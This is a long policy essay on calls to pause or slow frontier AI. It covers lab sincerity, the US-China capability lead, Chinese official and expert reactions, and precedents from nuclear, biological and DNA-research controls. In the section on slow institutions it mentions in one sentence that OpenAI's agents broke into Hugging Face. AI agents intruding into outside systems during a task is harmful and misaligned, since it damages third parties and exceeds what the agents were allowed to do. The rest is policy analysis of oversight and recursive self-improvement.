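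Sinofsky's remark is a fair test of sincerity but a poor guide to what would make the world safer. A company that stopped alone would lose money while its competitors continued, which is why the signatories asked for government help. They also asked only for the tools to slow down later, not for a pause now. Still, companies can take smaller steps that involve some sacrifice, and these are better evidence of sincerity than letters. OpenAI, for example, stopped some training for two weeks. According to Martin, Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public.

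The political scientist Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that every proposal in Amodei's September essay benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and had already adopted the testing it wanted governments to require of others. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

Karpf is especially doubtful about Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Without such a law, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited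 Enron before it collapsed.

METR's work at Anthropic partly supports both men. Anthropic allowed METR to publish harsh criticism, but could have vetoed it. An evaluator with legal rights of access would not depend on the company's goodwill.

Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also allows that the calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that extra time would help the leading laboratories strategically. Such mixed motives are a good reason not to let the companies write the rules, but a weak reason to have no rules, and Karpf himself wants the government to do more. Opponents of a slowdown also have money at stake, and some of the best-known supporters of a ban, such as Bengio and Hinton, do not run AI companies.

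### Slow institutions

Some critics think campaigners for a pause are trying to control the wrong thing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They think AI critics who concentrate on slowing capabilities share the industry's mistaken assumption that a strong enough AI will overcome every obstacle.

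Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying idea a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took time to do so. The newer essay recommends many defences against AI risks and calls resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected of them.

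Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt that the usual tests measure it. Like Naam, they see AI performing better on checkable tasks than on open-ended work, and they think the gap is growing. In their early tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The gap matters less if much of AI research turns out to be checkable, as making code faster already is.

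Their argument is convincing about benefits, because a hospital has to retrain staff, change its records and persuade regulators before a better model helps many patients. But some harms don't depend on the victim adopting AI, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Slow institutions may even increase the danger, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to repair their defences.

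If Kapoor and colleagues are right about AI's benefits, a pause would also delay them less than its critics fear, because organisations would spend the time learning to use the models they already have. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo the goal. Their position leaves room for a temporary pause in which institutions reform.

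### Does calling a pause impossible make it so?

Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. Grace's 2022 essay was largely a reply to this attitude among people who feared AI. She observed that they would spend years trying to design a safe superintelligence but dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one. She called this a "can't do attitude" and asked why they applied such different standards to two very hard problems.

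Grace also noticed that people tend to dismiss a delay as worthless if it cannot last forever, or a regulation if it cannot stop every project. She thinks a year or two could matter a great deal, because public opinion and relations between governments can change in that time. This is a good answer to critics who say a pause would not work because it would have gaps, but it doesn't address Belrose's complaint that a pause with gaps could be worse than none.

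Predicting that a pause will fail can also help make it fail, as Carlsmith warns about races that resemble a stag hunt. Politicians who hear that a pause is impossible won't pay for inspectors or open negotiations, and without that preparation a pause is harder to achieve.

But more confidence in cooperation helps only when distrust is the obstacle, and several powerful people seem not to believe in the danger. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Trump dismissed fears about AI in September and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his competitors' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his chief scientist signed the July letter.

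Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important AI lab leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. By September 2026, the leaders of four of the largest labs had publicly called for a slowdown. Two months later, according to MacCarthy and Klaus, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking vast amounts of computing power to train new models.

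## Would China join a slowdown or use it to catch up?

If the United States slowed down alone, it would lose part of its lead over China. How much this would matter depends first on the size of that lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have produced every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

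### Measuring the gap

These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The gap is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. In the data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the best Chinese model with 145. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point difference equals seven or eight months of progress. But scores for single models are rough. The confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 153, a range equal to almost a year of progress at that rate.

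Newer estimates of the lead are slightly shorter. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written just after the July 2026 letter, puts the raw lead at about four to eight months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. This compares types of model rather than countries, but it is a useful guide because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The average gap between the two types was eight points, almost as large as the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. If developers now cover eight points in four months, the frontier is moving faster than before, and a lead of fewer months doesn't mean that Chinese models are closer in ability.

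The debate about the gap revived on July 16, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The analyst scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. K3 came third in an independent ranking, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

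None of these comparisons includes models that American companies have built but not released, so the real lead may be longer than the published one.

### What keeps the gap open and what closes it

The US government uses export controls to limit China's compute, but it has changed the rules repeatedly. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, but it allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the stronger H200.

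Chinese manufacturers can replace only some of the missing chips. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes them. But the Dutch government does not let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, so SMIC has to use older ones, which need more steps and produce more faulty chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

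Export controls limit how many operations a Chinese company can run, and Chinese developers have compensated with better methods. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI used about 120 times as many for Grok 4, released four months earlier, but the two models scored 145 and 147. The estimate for Grok is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Still, OpenAI's GPT-5 also took roughly 16 times as many operations as Moonshot's model and scored only five points higher.

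Chips still matter because companies also need them to serve customers and run experiments, and a country with fewer chips can run fewer automated researchers. As AI does more of the research, export controls may slow China more than they have so far.

Some of China's efficiency comes from original research and some from copying. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A company can block suspicious accounts, but it can't sell a model without showing customers the answers. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US order that, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in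 Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), barred all non-US nationals from using them. That ban would also have made distillation harder.

A thief who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets the finished model without paying for the training. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better and to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Faisal (2026), *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Theft could erase a lead overnight, although the thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale.

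Open-weight releases help Chinese companies learn from one another, but they help American companies too. Their main effect during a slowdown would be commercial, because if American companies paused development, many of the cheap models competing with theirs would be Chinese. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cites Hugging Face figures that put Chinese models at 41% of the platform's downloads, more than the American share.

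### The American objection

After Amodei's first essay on pacing in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports both remarks, citing Reuters. Two days earlier, Johnson had accepted a need for "guardrails" but called the loss of America's edge a "national security threat", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

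The risk that China would catch up is a strong objection to a one-sided halt that lasts longer than the lead over China. It is a weaker objection to a shorter halt, unless any loss of lead is unacceptable. Amodei accepts part of the objection, since he would have democracies slow down only as much as they can while staying ahead. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

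The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though China is only four to eight months behind. The group favours a slowdown and doesn't show how it reached its one-year estimate, but the mechanism is plausible for any developer that depends on copying.

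### A halt of three, six or twelve months

Suppose the United States leads by seven months and stops improving its models while China continues. At its usual pace, China catches up in seven months. If it has less to copy and its pace falls by half, it takes fourteen months.

| Length of US halt | Lead left if China's pace is unaffected | Lead left if China's pace halves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
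| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 12 months | none: China is 5 months ahead | 1 month |

If the US paused AI development, China would close a seven-month gap in seven months at its usual pace, or in 14 months at half that pace. The AI Futures Project's estimate falls between these times. It has China closing a gap of four to eight months in a year, which implies one third to two thirds of its usual pace.

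A slowdown would reduce the American lead over China less than a halt would. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of progress, which would cut their lead from seven months to one if China's pace did not change. If China also halved its pace, the difference in capability would not shrink.

During a halt, China's pace would probably hold up at first and slow later. American companies would still be selling their current models, so Chinese developers would start with as much to copy as before and run out only as they approached the American level. A three-month halt might therefore shrink the American lead by nearly three months, while the later months of a long halt would each shrink it by less.

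The value of a month's lead also depends on when it is used. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a seven-month lead is almost a fourfold difference in time horizon, and it would be more if progress sped up. A country that uses its lead to slow down now won't have it later, when more capable AI could help with safety research and a mistake would be more dangerous. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive slowing should begin today, but all want it by about the time AI can fully automate coding.

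Racing does not reliably protect the American lead either. If China can steal each new model soon after it appears, faster American progress mostly gives China stronger models. The group suggests that slowing development while urgently improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses people.

### Officials in Beijing

Chinese leaders have often said that people must stay in control of AI. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI always to remain under human control, and a year later he and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and had to be safe, reliable and controllable. These statements are about control rather than speed, and a government can believe them and still want its companies to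 develop AI as fast as possible.

Many news outlets reported that Beijing had rejected Amodei's proposal. On September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. Qi presents this as a response to the slowdown debate, but Global Times reports that Guo was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. If so, he was objecting to China being described as a threat, and his answer is weak evidence about whether China would accept limits.

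*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for more government oversight of AI because he thought it threatened the Communist Party's control. He was not calling for an agreement with the United States, and a rule that protects the party from AI need not limit the size of training runs. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, said in the same article that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models but that an agreement was "a long way" off. After Trump and Xi met, their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a way to notify each other of incidents.

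### State media

Experts quoted in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, mostly describe the slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that those in the lead want everyone else to slow down when they find it harder to stay ahead. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, said American executives were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other companies.

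Their reading of the proposal as containment has a basis in Amodei's essay. He supported continued chip controls and stronger measures against distillation, argued that democracies must keep their lead, and wanted to bring China under similar limits on its pace. An American official who received the same offer from a Chinese company would probably also call it containment.

The experts also claim that the safety concerns are a cover for profit. American critics make the same claim, and it is hard to prove whoever makes it. Ma also predicted that no company would actually slow down. In late November Amodei and Altman said their companies had slowed some internal development, although these are the companies' own accounts.

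Xin Qiang of Fudan University made a different argument in the same newspaper. He told Chen that Washington's focus on containing China could draw attention away from safety, governance and long-term risks, and that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to build. Many American supporters of a slowdown make a similar complaint. But the editors choose which experts to quote, so these articles are a better guide to the official position than to the range of Chinese opinion.

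### Advisers, scientists and engineers

On December 2, 2026, Chinese scientists discussed the slowdown at an international forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gao did not want regulators to restrict AI over any single worry, but he would allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Kanchwala (2026) relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

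Gao's exception only partly overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because a system could help build a stronger successor without changing its own goals. Still, an adviser who rejects a general slowdown might support a narrower rule.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, was more worried, warning that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. His warning is similar to the American argument for a pause, though he did not conclude that a pause was needed.

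Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the forum without mentioning the dispute. Its article, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance") (谢, 2026), quoted speakers on legal frameworks, education and Hong Kong's role as a bridge between China and the world.

Fudan University's June analysis responds to an earlier report in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a coordinated pause. Its five authors doubt Anthropic's motives, noting that the report came three days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares. They also think a pause could not work because developers can hide training in private data centres, models change faster than diplomats can negotiate, and thousands of smaller developers would remain outside an agreement. They write that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. The point about small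 developers is the weakest, since few of them have the chips to train a frontier model.

They also explain why a Chinese reader might distrust Anthropic in particular. The company's ban on mass surveillance protects Americans but not foreigners. According to press reports they cite, Anthropic sent six engineers to help the US National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. An American would be equally suspicious of a Chinese company that proposed a pause while helping China's intelligence services.

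Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, took this distrust much further in a widely shared post. He compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the technology available to everyone.

Other Chinese scientists have called for limits. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Western researchers in a March 2024 statement in Beijing. One of its red lines was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Both men also signed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. Triolo said Chinese safety researchers are very concerned about loss of control, cyber attacks and biological risks, even though the public rarely discusses them.

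Chinese developers are working towards recursive self-improvement. In June, Chow's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) described them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan for AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). In *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Li (2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

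Some of their colleagues think recursive self-improvement is still distant. Qu Ao, formerly of ByteDance's AI research team, called it a gimmick for now in an interview for *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* ("AI giants hit the brakes together, but real self-improvement is still far off", 2026). He said researchers have so far completed only parts of the loop. A government that agreed with Qu would see little reason to give up progress to guard against recursive self-improvement.

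### What China would be agreeing to

A deal that slowed the US and China equally would keep China in second place. Amodei's version would also keep the chip controls, which make it harder for China to catch up. In November 2025, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, saw common ground on military AI but called effective cooperation "logically difficult" while US-China tensions continued (The Star, *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI*, 2025).

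China could gain from joining a slowdown. An AI catastrophe would harm China, whoever caused it. And if automated research depends heavily on compute, an all-out race favours the United States, which has more chips, so a limit on recursive self-improvement could stop China from falling further behind. But Chinese officials would have to take the danger seriously and believe that American companies were keeping to the limit.

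Nobody can tell from public statements which way the Chinese government would decide. A government that planned to use an American slowdown to catch up would reject Amodei's terms, praise human control and ask for international cooperation, but so would one willing to join on better terms. Scientists who sign statements can't commit the state, and Gao's seat on an advisory committee doesn't make his opinions policy. American politicians who are certain that China would never slow down have no better evidence.

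China's actions would be better evidence than its statements of whether it would join a slowdown. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States slow down first and see whether China follows. In its worked example, a three-month trial would shorten the US lead by one and a half to three months. The trial might reveal little, though, because a Chinese model released during those months would probably have begun training before the trial started.

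## Have states ever stopped or slowed a dangerous technology?

Governments have limited several dangerous technologies, but mostly ones they could do without, and some of the limits have since collapsed. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Value to those giving it up | Could others see cheating? | Who had to agree | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Only by inspecting Soviet territory | Two main powers | It never began |
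| SALT I, 1972 | Low, since each side kept enough missiles to destroy the other | Yes, by satellite | Two powers | Yes, but warheads multiplied |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Moderate | Yes, with inspectors | Two powers | For about 30 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Hardly | Nearly every state | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
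| Pause on some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | A few months of research | Partly | A small scientific field | Yes |
| Bans on editing embryos for pregnancy | Low so far | Often not | Every country with suitable clinics | Mostly, with one known breach |

### An offer to give up the bomb

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to government consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who judged that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed that a new UN authority own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

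Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, made it tougher. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States would have learned about Soviet uranium before giving up anything important. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring all bombs to be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

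Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials thought their monopoly gave them power over him. They also expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it, but the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

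An AI agreement would face the same difficulty over who goes first. If China opened its data centres before American companies slowed down, the United States could collect the information and then abandon the agreement. If American companies slowed down first, China could use the time to catch up and then refuse inspections.

### Counting missiles

SALT I, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A similar American proposal had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's missile silos without asking permission.

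SALT I limited American and Soviet missile launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. A cap on training compute would similarly leave developers free to improve their training methods.

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles, many of them on trucks that satellites could not reliably follow. American negotiators first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in America's most secret factories. They settled for more limited inspections and a sensor at a missile plant. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States left the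 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. New START provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, as Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* notes, but Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023. Even so, the world has less than a fifth as many warheads as at the 1986 peak, partly because of treaties and partly because the Cold War ended.

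In November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that this gap gives China less reason to accept limits. China has a similar reason to reject an AI slowdown that would keep it in second place.

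### A ban that nobody could check

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Germs are unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every state that joined, but did not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which posed as civilian research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected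 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating, but it stayed in the convention. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington generally avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. But the United States would have gained little by leaving this convention, since it no longer wanted the weapons.

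The Biological Weapons Convention survived almost two decades of large-scale cheating because the cheater never gained a decisive advantage, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive even one successful violation. Inspectors would also face a problem familiar from biology, where the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Similarly, the same chips can run a search engine or train a frontier model.

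### Scientists who held back

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists appear to have complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated.

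The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the closest precedent for a successful pause. It delayed researchers by only a few months and ended with rules for resuming the work. Public agencies funded much of the research and could withdraw their money from anyone who ignored the rules. The pause also began before the technology had an industry. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded in 1976. In contrast, companies had already invested billions of dollars in AI by the time of the first letter calling for a pause.

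Some 70 countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway, hoping to make twin girls resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. Regulators had not noticed, and the twins' births became public only when a journalist found the trial registration and He Jiankui announced them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its laws.

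No other case has come to light, which suggests that punishment and disgrace deter scientists even when detection is poor. But there is also little demand for editing, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening embryos. American start-ups have begun to raise money for embryo-editing research, and the bans will be harder to uphold if the technique becomes safe and profitable.

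### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that distrust alone doesn't explain the failures, because a government that distrusts its rival can ask to inspect, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. They argue that the real difficulty is that inspectors see more than whether the rival is complying. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that one side learns how to attack or outbuild the other.

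In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success is immediately obvious to everyone, while the watching state detects a failed attempt with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

where *S* is the most the other state can offer as a reward for complying, which the cheater loses on discovery, and *G* is what it would gain from the new weapon. Suppose *S* = 3, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, monitoring has to catch only 19% of failed attempts. The figure rises to 50% if the chance of success is 20%, and to about 90% if it is 30%. The faster a cheater can succeed, the closer the monitoring has to be.

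Monitoring also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than this limit allows, no agreement can work. If inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying, the limit would disappear, and in the model an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

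Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, and inspecting his palaces would have revealed how to get past his guards. He had reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

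Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have distinguished civilian from military production, but Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were.

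The theory fits these cases well, but it relies heavily on what officials thought about the risks of inspection, and officials may exaggerate those risks to avoid a deal they dislike for other reasons. The theory also has trouble explaining the Biological Weapons Convention. If monitoring was too weak to deter cheating, the theory predicts no agreement, yet the states signed one, so it explains the Soviet Union's cheating better than its decision to join.

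### Inspecting a data centre

An inspector checking whether a company was training a forbidden model might also see its training methods, model weights or customers' data. That information could help a rival catch up, and details of the power supply and cooling could help a saboteur. The building may also hold military secrets. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude alongside its Maven targeting system in the war with Iran.

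Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests limiting what outsiders can already observe, such as the number and size of large data centres. Like battleships, large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. A rule about research methods would be more like the failed limits on aircraft, because inspectors would have to look closely at mostly civilian work.

Their theory also suggests that civilian sites in open countries are easier to inspect than military sites in closed ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. A similar AI agreement could exempt military data centres, but a government might then train forbidden models there.

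Coe and Vaynman say three things can ease the problem: a trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying, better monitoring from outside, and more open societies. The INF sensor is an encouraging precedent for checks that reveal a violation and little else, and researchers have proposed similar methods for AI chips.

### Mafia families and nuclear powers

Ferguson compares AI companies to the mafia families who fought over American rackets in the 1950s, and the United States and China to the nuclear powers before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Narcotics, like AI, were a fast-growing business in which a few groups competed without effective regulation. He notes, however, that the US government prohibited narcotics but has chosen to unleash AI.

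He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. But in his own account, the mafia wars lasted until prosecutors broke up the families' governing commission in the 1980s. If the comparison holds, the companies are unlikely to restrain one another for long unless a government enforces the agreement.

Prohibition has failed to stop the drug trade because drugs are cheap to make, easy to smuggle and in demand everywhere. Ferguson does not develop the comparison with AI, but an open-weight model is even easier to smuggle than drugs. Training a new frontier model is more like enriching uranium, since both require large facilities and scarce equipment.

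Ferguson proposes that governments pursue a détente modelled on the arms-control agreements of the 1970s and a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. Nuclear non-proliferation worked better than many expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. However, governments have had decades to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas Ferguson quotes an Anthropic estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

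He also argues that China should want an agreement now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American cyberattack. The Soviet Union, by contrast, would not discuss limits until it had caught up. His argument makes sense if China mainly fears attack, but China's reluctance to accept nuclear limits suggests it may prefer to catch up first, as the Soviet Union did.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

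AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for cases in which people held back a technology despite large rewards, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three such cases, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them.

Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might provide benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and environmental groups have blocked even small experiments. Many countries restricted nuclear power, and safety rules raised the cost of building American plants about tenfold. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethical rules prevented this until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies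 not pursued* estimates that the delay caused at least 100,000 deaths, though the figure is very rough.

In all three cases, strong social norms made it hard for anyone to go ahead. Regulators had little reason to take risks, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something useful. Limits on use also slowed development. When countries built fewer reactors, for example, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

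As AI Impacts points out, its cases may be poor guides to AI because it is unclear who could have profited from the technologies' large benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps everyone but earns the plant's owner nothing, while AI companies can charge for each improvement. The early taboo on geoengineering research also depended on a small scientific community, whereas AI already employs many thousands of researchers.

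Countries held back the peaceful use of nuclear technology while building large arsenals. Ferguson observes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors. Even a strong public reaction against AI might therefore restrict medical tools more than military ones.

### Two lessons people draw from history

People who favour an AI agreement often point to nuclear arms control. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT talks showed even bitter rivals could cooperate on existential issues. That is correct, and a good answer to anyone who thinks the United States and China are too hostile to agree on anything.

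But SALT I did not require either country to give up its ability to destroy the other. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. The Baruch Plan, which would have taken the decisive weapon away, is a closer parallel to a halt, and it failed. SALT is a better precedent for a slowdown that leaves both sides with powerful AI.

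States have stopped profitable technologies before. Germany closed working nuclear plants. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. However, manufacturers could sell substitutes, which made the ban much easier to accept.

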